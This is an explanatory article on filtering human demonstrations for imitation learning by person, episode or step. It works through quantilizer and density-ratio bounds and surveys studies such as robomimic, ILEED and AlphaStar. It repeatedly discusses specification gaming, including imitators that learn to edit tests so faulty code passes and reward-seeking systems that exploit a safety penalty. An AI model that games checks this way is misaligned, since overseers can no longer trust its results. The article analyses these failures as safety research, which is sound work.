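# Filtering human demonstrations by person, by episode or by step

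## Human demonstrations and the three units a filter can remove

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of people doing a task. Developers record what a person saw at each moment and what the person did next, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts for itself and a human expert rewards or penalizes what it does. In imitation learning, the model learns from the difference between its behavior and the expert's. Language models learn to write this way, by predicting how a human author would continue a text, and developers use the same method to teach robots to handle objects and software agents to operate a computer.

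The simplest way to train a model on human demonstrations, which many papers call behavior cloning, is to maximize the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. Each recorded pair counts equally, even if the action was clumsy or dishonest. With enough recordings and a flexible enough model, the probabilities settle near the frequencies in the data. For example, if people in some situation pressed the wrong button 7 times in 100, the model presses it about 7% of the time. The choice of recordings therefore determines the model's behavior, and developers usually clean them before training.

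### One recording, three units

In an invented example, a programmer named Dana is recorded repairing a program until its automated tests pass. The program calculates postage for a web shop that promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but it charges for an order of exactly 50, so a test fails. Dana's computer logs each action and what was on her screen. At step 1 she reads the error message. At step 6 she deletes a line the program needs, and at step 8 she puts it back. At step 12 she has the test file open and could change the expected price so that the faulty program passes, but she closes the file. At step 17 she corrects the comparison in the program, and at step 20 she runs the tests and they pass.

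Dana is the demonstrator, the person whose recorded behavior serves as training data. Her whole attempt, from step 1 to step 20, is an episode; some papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". A step is one action together with the situation in which she took it. A person filter keeps or drops everything Dana has recorded. An episode filter keeps or drops this one attempt, usually based on how it ended. A step filter can drop the mistaken deletion at step 6 and keep the other nineteen steps. The filter's acceptance rate is the share of the data it keeps.

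Developers filter demonstrations to remove mistakes, low-skill work and bad faith. Even good demonstrators misread things and delete the wrong line. Low-skill work gets in because imitation data has to come from people who can do the task, and experts may charge much more than the non-experts who can give ordinary feedback (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes earlier work by Askell and colleagues on the resulting trade-off between training on a small amount of the very best data and imitating many examples of lower quality. Demonstrators paid per repaired program have an incentive to cheat, because they earn the same fee if they edit the test instead. Bad behavior can also come from data that paid staff didn't produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model trained on human text should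 absorb malicious behavior and the full range of human goals along with the language.

According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. A developer who wants a model that programs better than the average demonstrator therefore has to raise the average quality of the demonstrations, and the easiest way is to delete the weaker recordings.

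### Why stay close to people at all

There is, however, a safety argument for leaving the data unfiltered. People who repair software make mistakes, and a few cheat, but hardly any do something catastrophic during an ordinary repair. An agent that does the same things about as often should cause catastrophes about as rarely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should be aligned too. The distribution of behavior in the unfiltered recordings is called the base distribution, and it serves as the standard of ordinary conduct.

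Developers of language models rely on a version of this argument. They first train a model to predict human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows as the improved model departs from the predictive one. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is largest when the new model makes likely something that the old one made very unlikely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that outcomes that are very rare under the predictive model therefore stay very rare, then describes how this can fail. The penalty also makes the system give up the best strategies along with the worst.

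The strength of the argument depends on which people the system resembles. A language model learns from everybody in its training text, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the prompt tends to elicit one particular human persona. Because operators cannot foresee every prompt, a system that stays "close to human behavior" could faithfully imitate a careful engineer in one session and a fraud in the next.

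### Proxies and the quantilizer

The developer wants Dana's recording to show an honest repair. A computer cannot tell from a log whether a repair was honest, but it can check whether the tests passed. A measurable sign like this, used in place of what is really wanted, is called a proxy. Proxy exploitation means satisfying the proxy without doing what it stands for, as Dana would have done by changing the expected price at step 12. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples from machine learning. A system trained to score points in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for velocity grew large legs and fell over.

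Another common name for the problem is specification gaming. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term wherever the reward function or the training data gives the system incentives that its designers would not want. Training data alone can cause the problem in imitation, because an imitator can learn to edit tests from recordings in which somebody edits them, without any reward. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the general problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Passing tests, for example, tends to go with good repairs until people try very hard to pass the tests.

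In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a proxy, which she called the quantilizer.

1. Start from a base distribution D, for instance the probability with which a person would take each available action.
2. Rank the actions by their score on the proxy.
3. Discard everything except the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution.
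4. Pick at random from what is left, in the same proportions as before.

With q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes an optimizer that picks the best-scoring action people ever take. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, illustrates the values in between with a system whose task is to reduce cancer. A maximizer might do this by giving people some other fatal illness. People hardly ever consider such a thing, so a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it, however well it scores.

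The bound follows from step 4. If the quantilizer keeps one tenth of the base and rescales it to fill the whole, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. In general Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. Let h(a) be the harm that the proxy fails to register, never less than zero. Then

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

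A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If ordinary conduct does 5 euros of unnoticed damage per action on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 50 euros on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 500. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are among the top scorers, which is where proxy exploitation puts them. A pure maximizer has no such limit, since it may choose something that people never do, and the base distribution gives no information about such actions. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that satisfy this bound.

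The condition that h is never negative is more important than it seems. Suppose the proxy also misses some benefits, such as a clear comment that saves a colleague an afternoon. Then the base can look harmless on average because hidden benefits cancel hidden harms, and selection by score may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the unmeasured part of performance has an upper limit, though the guarantee weakens as the limit rises. When the unmeasured part has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain imitation or plain optimization does better than quantilizing. When it has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

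Carey also tested the method on recorded human play in three simulated tasks, ranking the episodes by a deliberately poor proxy and training a model to imitate the top fraction. In one task, a one-legged robot had to keep hopping and cover ground, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. Systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with a model that imitated all the recorded play, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% of episodes did substantially better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments were small, with five runs per setting, and they are better evidence against maximizing a bad proxy than for filtering.

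### A base that somebody has reason to trust

The guarantee limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if the base distribution's expected harm is small. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any single apple. They ask where a trusted heap comes from and how anyone would estimate its average error, but leave both questions open. MIRI concedes that the guarantee depends on the base distribution, and adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *MONA* (2025), a paper about systems that game their rewards over many steps, lists related drawbacks in a table of safety methods. It notes that quantilization requires a difficult judgment about what is good enough, and that methods that keep a system near a safe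 starting policy measure distance in a way that has no connection with risk.

A model trained to imitate people can also differ from the people themselves. In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, trusted humans never take a certain action, but a model trained on their behavior gives it a small probability because it cannot quite rule it out. A third system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the humans. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy that earns nearly the maximum reward has a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the humans behaved, provided that the event and the reward are simple to describe. The imitator has to remain uncertain in a new situation, and a reward-seeking system can exploit that uncertainty. They found this happening when they fine-tuned a language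 model, Mixtral 8x7B, with a penalty for KL divergence from an imitator, and they call the result bad though not catastrophic. Their proposed remedy, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, is so far theoretical, because nobody can compute it in full.

Filtering adds its own problem, because the filter also relies on proxies for how a competent and honest person behaves. A person filter uses a track record, a skill test or a suspicion, an episode filter usually uses the last line of the log, and a step filter uses a reviewer's verdict. Filtering on any of these makes whatever behavior satisfies the proxy more common in the data. Carey's method makes the link between filtering and optimization explicit, because it is both a quantilizer and a filter on episodes. A developer who deletes every failed attempt runs the same procedure with a pass-or-fail score, so deletion is a mild form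 of optimization. If the developer then treats the cleaned recordings as the standard for ordinary conduct, staying close to them means staying close to data that a proxy has already selected. The safety argument then holds only if there is some reason, independent of the proxy, to trust the cleaned data.

### Ten people and a thousand repairs

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the three units on the same data. Ten people each make 100 attempts at the kind of repair Dana made, for a total of 1,000 episodes. Each episode has 20 steps, and at exactly one of them the demonstrator could edit the test, which guarantees a pass. Eight of the ten people are ordinary programmers, including Dana. One is an expert, and one is an exploiter who edits the test in half of their attempts.

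| | People | Honest passes | Passes by editing the test | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary programmer | 8 | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| The expert | 1 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| The exploiter | 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| All 1,000 episodes | 10 | 605 | 58 | 337 |

Of the 1,000 episodes, 663 pass and 58 (5.8%) are exploits. The exploiter produced 50 of the exploits, and the eight ordinary programmers produced one each. In a log that records only pass or fail, the exploiter would look like the best of the ten, with 90 passes to the expert's 85.

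Exploits look much rarer when counted by step, at 58 in 20,000, or 0.29%, but only 1,000 of those steps offered the chance. If nothing in the situation distinguished one demonstrator from another, an imitator trained on all of the recordings would edit the test about 5.8% of the time when it could. If the situation does carry such clues, such as the style of the code, the imitator would edit the test about half the time in sessions that resemble the exploiter's, about 1% of the time in sessions that resemble an ordinary programmer's, and almost never in sessions that resemble the expert's.

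## How far each filter can move the data from its source

If the developer in the ten-person example deletes the failed repairs, 663 episodes remain, including all 58 with edited tests, so the exploit's share of the data rises from 5.8% to 8.75%. The density ratio measures this change as a behavior's probability after filtering divided by its probability before, which is about 1.51 here.

The maximum ratio depends on whether the filter removes data by person, by episode or by step. A step filter usually removes much less data than a person filter, but it can allow a larger increase in a rare behavior, because the imitator applies what it has learned again at each step of an episode.

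### A limit set by the share kept

The quantilizer's limit of 1/q applies to any filter, with the acceptance rate p in place of q. A behavior b that makes up a share D(b) of the original data gains most if the filter keeps every instance of it, and its share K(b) of the kept data is then D(b)/p. In general,

K(b) ≤ D(b)/p.

The density ratio K(b)/D(b) therefore never exceeds 1/p. This holds for any filtering rule, including a skill test, a coin toss or a reviewer who secretly favors cheating. The ratio can fall to zero, however, because any filter that drops something can remove a behavior completely, such as an unusual but honest way of repairing programs that only one demonstrator uses.

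If a developer keeps two of ten people who contributed equally, p is 0.2 and no behavior becomes more than 5 times as common. In the example, the two people with the most passes are the exploiter and the expert. If the developer keeps them, edited tests appear in 50 of 200 episodes, or 25%, which is 4.3 times the original share. The ratio stays below 5 only because the ordinary programmers had made eight of the edits. The acceptance rate is the share of data kept, not the share of people, so if the two had together recorded only 50 of the 1,000 episodes, the limit would be 20.

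The episode filter that keeps 663 of 1,000 attempts can increase the share of any kind of attempt by a factor of at most 1/0.663, or 1.51. Attempts that edited the tests reach this limit because all of them passed. The share of an honest method that always works would grow by the same factor.

The largest ratio matters more than the average one because nobody knows in advance which behavior causes the unseen harm. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* illustrates this with an adversary who places all of the unseen harm on whichever action a strategy favors most. As long as unseen harm is never negative, the person filter above can raise its average to at most 5 times the level in the source data, and the episode filter to at most 1.51 times.

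The limit multiplies a starting frequency, which depends on whether the developer counts people, episodes or steps. Edited tests, for example, are twenty times rarer when counted by step than by episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for a system that guards against false rewards by choosing at random among high-scoring options. Choosing among individual states works if few of them give a false reward, but choosing among whole strategies may not help at all, since many strategies can collect their reward from the same faulty state.

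### Why step limits multiply

Let w(s,a) be the chance that a reviewer accepts action a in situation s, and let π₀(a|s) be the probability that a person takes it. The share of human actions that the reviewer accepts in that situation is

Z(s) = Σ π₀(a|s)·w(s,a), summed over the possible actions.

An imitator trained on the accepted steps learns

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·w(s,a)/Z(s).

It behaves as if it drew actions the way a person would and redrew until the reviewer accepted one. In any one situation, this can make an action at most 1/Z(s) times more likely, which is the 1/p limit again.

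An episode has many steps, however, and the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. The environment responds to the imitator as it did to people, so its probabilities cancel in the comparison. What remains is

P(path, imitator)/P(path, people) = Π w(sₜ,aₜ)/Z(sₜ) ≤ Π 1/Z(sₜ).

*AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on language models that must write within fixed rules, derives the same product for a model that removes forbidden options at each step. The sums in the denominators differ between permitted texts, so they don't cancel, and the model no longer produces these texts in their original proportions.

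If a reviewer rejects 5% of the actions at each of 20 steps, the filter can raise an episode's probability relative to the source by a factor of at most (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8. If the reviewer rejects 10% at each of 100 steps, the limit is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 37,600, even though the filter still keeps 90% of the data. A person filter would have to keep only one in 37,600 demonstrators to have the same limit.

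The paths that reach this limit are those in which the reviewer objects to no step. When people err independently at 10% of their steps, about one attempt in 37,600 gets through 100 steps without an error, but the imitator does so every time. Each of its actions is ordinary, but a collection of 1,000 episodes probably contains no run like it.

Most harmful behavior becomes likelier by much less than the limit, because the filter multiplies the probability of a one-step harm only once. Suppose the reviewer overlooks edited tests but rejects 5% of the actions at every step for clumsiness. The edit becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely at the step where it is possible. The rejections at the other 19 steps change how neatly the imitator works, but they affect the edit only if they also change how often the imitator gets the chance to cheat. A harmful plan would become the full 2.8 times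 as likely only if it needed a particular accepted action at each of the 20 steps.

Rejections also have to be selective to move the data from its source. A reviewer who rejects one action in twenty at random has the same w for all actions, so w/Z is exactly 1 and the imitator learns the same thing from slightly less data. In many situations, a careful reviewer has nothing to reject. In the example, a reviewer who catches every edited test rejects 58 of 1,000 actions at one step and none at the other 19, which gives a product of 1/0.942, or 1.06.

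Because no probability can exceed 1, the more common a behavior is, the less filtering can multiply its probability. Something that occurs in 5.8% of episodes can become at most 17 times likelier. Only behavior rarer than one in 37,600 could gain the full factor. This limit offers little reassurance, because the reason for staying close to human behavior is to avoid rare catastrophes.

The limit also depends on how the rejections are spread across steps. Rejecting 5% of the actions at each of 20 steps can make a path up to 2.8 times likelier. Rejecting half of the actions at two steps and none at the other 18 also removes 5% of the data, but the limit is 2 × 2 = 4. If nine people in ten do something unacceptable in some situation, whatever the tenth person did there becomes ten times likelier in one step. A developer therefore needs the acceptance rate for each kind of situation to calculate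 the limit. This compounding is also one way to understand MIRI's caveat about quantilizers in repeated games, since a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each of 20 steps could make a path up to 10²⁰ times likelier.

### From the kept data to a trained imitator

The step limit applies directly to the imitator's behavior, but the limits for filtering by person or by episode apply only to the recordings. A model trained on those recordings may exceed these limits, even if it has learned the recordings perfectly.

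For a person filter that keeps a fraction p of the episodes, the 1/p limit carries over to the imitator if the rule depends only on who the demonstrators are, they drew their tasks from the same pool, and the imitator can use the whole history of the episode. At each step, a perfect imitator in effect weighs the kept demonstrators by how well their habits fit the episode so far, then acts as that mixture of people would. Multiplying its probabilities over all the steps gives the same distribution as the kept people's episodes, in which nothing is more than 1/p times likelier than before filtering. Chance events in the environment don't break this limit, because a rule based on identity doesn't favor lucky runs.

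If the developer ranks people by their pass rates in the recordings being filtered, someone with only a few attempts may rank high by luck. With one attempt per person, filtering by person is the same as filtering by episode.

Two demonstrators are enough to show why an imitator needs the history. Ann always copies a database and then clears the original, while Ben does neither. Suppose the screen at the second step looks the same in both cases. An imitator trained equally on both people, seeing only the current screen, makes a copy half the time and then clears the original half the time, whether or not it made a copy. In a quarter of its runs it destroys the only copy of the data, which neither Ann nor Ben ever did. No finite ratio bounds this increase, because the behavior's original probability was zero. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when the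 recordings come from a mixture of policies, the situation must include the full history, and that models such as transformers make this feasible.

Episode filters run into trouble with luck. Russo gives the formula for an imitator trained only on successful episodes. Let V(s) be the chance that a person in situation s eventually succeeds, and let Q(s,a) be the chance after taking action a there. Then

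π(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·Q(s,a)/V(s).

An action that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 becomes 1.8 times likelier. Along a path these factors multiply, as they do for a step filter. But if the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same result, the chance of success after an action equals the chance in the next situation. Each numerator then cancels the following denominator:

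(V₂/V₁) · (V₃/V₂) · … · (1/Vₙ) = 1/V₁.

V₁ is the chance of success at the start, which is the acceptance rate p. The product therefore reduces to 1/p, and this limit also holds for the imitator, provided every episode starts from the same task. The condition is needed because drawing a task at random is also a form of chance. If people succeed at only 10% of their attempts on the hardest tasks, behavior on those tasks can become up to ten times as likely, however high the overall pass rate.

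The cancellation fails when results depend on chance. In an invented example, people complete a repair half the time. They start by either rewriting the calculation, which leads to success 90% of the time, or patching it, which leads to success 10% of the time, and they choose each equally often. After a rewrite, the repair always succeeds unless the test server crashes, which happens one time in five and lowers the chance of success to 50%. People then either restart the server, which raises the chance to 90%, or wait, which lowers it to 10%, and they again choose each equally often.

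In the human demonstrations, the path of a rewrite, a crash and a restart has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. The filter keeps half of all episodes, so it can at most double the probability of any path. An imitator trained on the successes rewrites 90% of the time and restarts 90% of the time, and the server still crashes in one case out of five. The path now has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162, which is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times the original and above the filter's limit of 2.

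The kept recordings do stay within the limit. The path has probability 0.09 in them, only 1.8 times the original, because crashes lower the chance of success and so are rarer in successful episodes, at 11% of rewrites instead of 20%. Russo explains that selecting successful episodes also selects for good luck in the environment, which an imitator can't reproduce by copying the actions. The gap widens if crashes can repeat. With ten such choices in a row, each separated by another crash, the path becomes about 357 times likelier for the imitator, while the limit is still 2. An episode filter can therefore compound much as a step filter does when accidents are common.

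All of this assumes perfect learning. Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect learning in terms of Δ, the amount by which a model's prediction loss per kept episode exceeds the lowest possible loss. In a deterministic environment, the model's success rate differs from the perfect imitator's by at most √(Δ/2), so a Δ of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. Imperfect learning matters most for rare behavior. A model could do something in 2% of its runs that no kept episode contains, and its excess loss would be only about 0.02. If people did that thing once in a million episodes, the model would do it 20,000 times as often. A ratio computed from the data doesn't measure this kind of error.

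### Masking a bad step or dropping its episode

A developer who finds a bad step has two ways of removing it. Masking leaves the step in the context that the model reads but does not train the model to produce it. Dropping deletes the whole episode. Let G(s,a) be the chance that the reviewer accepts every later step after a person takes action a in situation s. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the imitator learns

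masking: π₀(a|s)·w(s,a)

dropping: π₀(a|s)·w(s,a)·G(s,a).

If the chance of later acceptance is the same whatever the person does now, G cancels and both methods give the same reweighting in that situation. This is true of the test edits if the reviewer rejects nothing else. Masking removes 58 actions at the critical step and dropping removes 58 episodes, so either way the model learns that step from the same 942 actions. The limits also agree. If the reviewer independently rejects 5% of actions at each of 20 steps, 36% of the episodes contain no rejected step, which gives the same limit as before, 1/0.36 = 2.8.

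Dropping and masking leave different situations in the training data, however. Dropping deletes all 1,160 steps of the 58 episodes, while masking deletes only the 58 edits and keeps the other 1,102 steps. Those steps include the situations that arise after an edit, which dropping removes entirely.

Dana's recording shows why somebody might want to keep such situations. If the reviewer rejects her deletion at step 6, a masked recording still trains the model to put the line back at step 8. If the developer drops every episode with a deletion, no recording shows a program with a line missing, and a model that deletes one by accident has no human example to follow. Keeping the later steps also has a drawback. When a person cheats by editing a test and only that edit is masked, the model still learns to run the tests and hand in the work afterwards.

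When the chance of later acceptance depends on the present action, even the reweighting differs. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which a model writes three binary digits at random, and only sequences with exactly one 1 are valid. The model can either generate whole sequences and reject the invalid ones, or mask any digit that would make a valid sequence impossible. The paper studies generation rather than training, but the probabilities follow the same formulas.

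| Sequence | No filter | Rejecting whole sequences | Masking digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Masking leaves the first digit at even odds because either choice can still lead to a valid sequence. But a 0 leads to two valid sequences and a 1 to only one, so rejecting whole sequences makes the first digit 0 two thirds of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that, in general, a model must weight each option by its probability of eventually leading to a valid sequence to match the result of rejecting whole sequences.

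In a software repair, the first digit might stand for a programmer's decision to start changing code before reading the error message. That decision may be harmless but often lead to a bad deletion later. Dropping makes such starts rarer, while masking leaves them as common as they were among people and removes only the deletions. An imitator trained with masking can then reach situations where most people went wrong and the reviewer accepted very little, and the density ratio there is large. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the corresponding danger in text generation, where masking at each step can lead a model into improbable sequences from which it is hard or impossible to recover. Three of the eight possible sequences in the table are valid, so rejecting whole sequences makes each valid one 2.67 times likelier,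 whereas masking makes the sequence 100 four times likelier.

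## Excluding people by skill, track record or suspected bad faith

Excluding a demonstrator removes that person's good episodes along with the bad ones. In the ten-person example, excluding the exploiter removes 50 edited tests, but also 40 honest repairs and 10 honest failures. The other nine people's recordings stay unchanged, including their mistakes, recoveries and occasional edited tests.

### Three reasons to drop somebody

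A developer can exclude people who do badly on a separate skill test, have a poor record of past outcomes, or seem to act in bad faith.

A skill test taken before recording starts doesn't use the recorded attempts, so it doesn't favor the ones that happened to go well. It selects people who are good at the test's tasks while somebody is watching, and it hardly measures honesty. The exploiter in the example is a capable programmer who repaired the program in 40 of the 50 attempts without an edited test (80%), against about 61% for the ordinary programmers. If those attempts are typical, a test with locked files would rank the exploiter second, behind the expert at 85%. A developer who hired the top two scorers would get the same pair as one who ranked people by pass rate, and the same 25% share of edited tests.

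A track record is based on outcomes from real work, so filtering by it selects for anything that produces good outcomes, including easy assignments, luck and cheating as well as skill.

Signs of bad faith might be changes to files the demonstrator had no reason to touch, an implausibly high pass rate, or answers pasted from an AI model. Excluding people who show these signs leaves mostly honest people, but it also misses a few careful cheats and removes honest people who work in unusual ways.

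### Whether dropping weaker people helps

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how weaker demonstrators affect a model trained to imitate them in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study known as robomimic. Six people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control. Two were experienced (the "better" pair), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, and the weaker operators took longer to finish. In the Square task, the arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod.

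The researchers trained several kinds of imitator on demonstrations from different subsets of the operators. The table gives success rates on Square for a plain imitator, which uses only the current situation, and a recurrent one, which also uses what has happened so far.

| Operators in the data | Episodes | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
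| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Filtering by person helps the imitator without history. It scores 58.7% when trained on the better pair alone and 52.7% when the other four people are added, even though they triple the data. The same filter hurts the imitator with history, which scores 66.0% when trained on the better pair alone and 78.0% when trained on all six people. Adding even just the inexperienced pair to the better pair raises its score to 73.3%.

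The demonstrators' quality still matters a great deal. With either model, 100 episodes from the better pair beat 200 episodes from the other four people. A separate set of 200 episodes from one experienced operator gave 84.0% with history, more than any mixture reached. That operator was both skilled and consistent, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and consistency. The rows in the table also differ in both people and number of episodes, so some of the benefit from the worse pair may come from having more data. The comparison still matches the choice facing a developer with a fixed set of recordings, because excluding people always leaves fewer episodes.

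The difference between the two models fits the example of Ann and Ben, where an imitator without history blended their habits into something neither of them did. Mandlekar and colleagues found that adding history raised the success rate on Square by about 5 points when one person supplied the data, and by about 25 points when six people did. Each figure is an average of three training runs and counts only the best version of the model from each run, which inflates all the results. Filtering also matters only when the task is hard enough. On a simpler task, moving a can from one bin to another, the imitator with history succeeded at least 92% of the time on every subset.

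An older and much larger case comes from the computer game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar, starting with imitation of recorded human games. The developers used 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500 on the game's online ladder, the top 22%. They then trained the imitator further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The rating filters people and the win filters episodes. After the second stage, the imitator beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time, up from 87%, in the one match-up they report. Because the second stage applied both filters together, it is unclear how much of the 9-point gain came from each.

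The second stage used about 1.6% as many games as the first. If those games came from the first set, a habit found only among winning masters could have become about 60 times as common in the training data. The finished imitators earned ratings of only 3,544 to 3,947, depending on which of the game's three races they played. Those ratings were more than 2,200 points below that of the weakest player in the final training set. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the imitator, later raised AlphaStar's ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275. The strict filter on players improved the examples, but the imitators did not acquire most of the skill those examples showed. StarCraft is also well suited to filtering, because the developers wanted an agent that wins, and players have few ways to fake a win.

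### Unskilled or merely different

Demonstrations from someone who is competent at a task can still make an imitator worse. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a base model on 50 demonstrations of the Square task from a proficient operator, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. They then trained again with 50 more demonstrations, taken from one operator at a time. More data from the same proficient operator raised the success rate to 54.3%, while data from one of robomimic's "okay" operators lowered it to 27.3%. One operator might, for instance, reach across the table and then down for the nut, while another reaches down and then across. Either works, but a model that mixes the two may fail. The models had no access to history, which is also the condition under which data from robomimic's weaker operators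 hurt performance.

Their remedy scores each step of a new demonstration by its compatibility with the base model. If five copies of the base model make similar predictions, the situation is familiar, and an action scores lower the further it is from the prediction, reaching zero past a threshold. If the copies disagree, the situation is unfamiliar, and any action gets the full score because the model has something to learn there. This is strictly a step filter, with one person's habits as its standard. Dropping the low-scoring steps raised the result on Square from 27.3% to 37.3% for the least compatible operator and from 54.3% to 61.0% for the most compatible.

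Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the filtered data did at least as well as the base model, but their results don't support this in every case. When the task was to put a hammer in a drawer, the base model succeeded 24.7% of the time. With filtered data from two of the four additional operators, the success rates were 12.0% and 4.0%. Excluding both people altogether would have worked better here.

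Filtering afterwards also did little in a study where 16 new users had to fit a round nut onto a peg. The base model succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding the users' uninstructed demonstrations lowered the rate to 9.6%, and filtering them gave 9.7%. Another group saw examples of the base operator's style, got live red and green signals while they worked, and had to redo any demonstration with more than 5% incompatible steps. Their data raised the success rate to 15.7%. In a task where a real robot had to slide a fried egg onto a plate, instruction raised the rate from 30% to 85%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the four participants gave their uninstructed demonstrations first.

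Instructing people preserves more data than excluding them, but it also makes them act alike, because the method treats the first operator's preferences as correct. If the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, later operators must do the same or see a red warning. Applied to software repair, a compatibility score would penalize editing a test if the base programmer never did so, but it would also penalize an honest programmer who prefers to rewrite a function from scratch.

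A softer approach keeps everyone's data and estimates how far to trust each person. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call theirs ILEED. It needs to know which person recorded which episode, but nobody has to say who is good. For a choice among a fixed number of actions |A|, the method assumes that person i behaves like this in situation s:

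πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s)·π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/|A|.

π* is the behavior of an ideal demonstrator, and ρᵢ(s) is person i's expertise in situation s, on a scale from 0 (random actions) to 1 (ideal actions). The method calculates ρ by matching a description of the situation's demands against a description of the person's skills. It searches for the π* and the levels of expertise that together make the recordings most probable. If every ρ is set to 1, the method becomes ordinary imitation.

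On robomimic's Square data, ILEED averaged 66.4% across the seven subsets of operators, against 61.6% for the imitator with history. The gain was largest for small subsets. For example, with data from only the worse pair, ILEED reached 46.7% against 39.3%. With all six people, the two methods tied at 78.0%. Beliaev and colleagues also ran ILEED on about 10 million online chess games, grouping the players into five levels by rating. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

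In these tests each person had one level of expertise for all situations, because letting it vary brought no improvement. Recognizing that someone is good at one task and bad at another helped only in a simulation, where three artificial demonstrators were each expert at one of three small tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The trained model scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When the demonstrators acted correctly at least half the time outside their specialties, the model did slightly worse than the best of them.

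ILEED models bad demonstrations as random noise and does not represent dishonesty. Suppose that at the critical step of a repair, a programmer can only edit the test or fix the program. An ordinary programmer, who edits the test 1% of the time, fits the equation with a ρ of 0.98. The exploiter edits it half the time, which matches random choice, so ρ is 0 and the method ignores that person's behavior at this step. In practice a programmer has thousands of possible actions, and someone acting at random would almost never open the test file and type in exactly the wrong price. The equation then can't describe a person who makes that same dishonest choice half the time. If most of the demonstrators cheated, cheating would become the best estimate of π*, and ILEED would rate the honest minority as bad programmers.

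### How much a track record reveals

A pass rate from a small number of attempts is mostly noise. Each ordinary programmer in the example passes 61% of the time. Chance alone moves the observed rate by about 5 points in either direction over 100 attempts, and by about 15 over 10 attempts. Among eight equally good people, the luckiest will typically have a pass rate of about 68% after 100 attempts and about 83% after 10, which is close to the expert's 85%.

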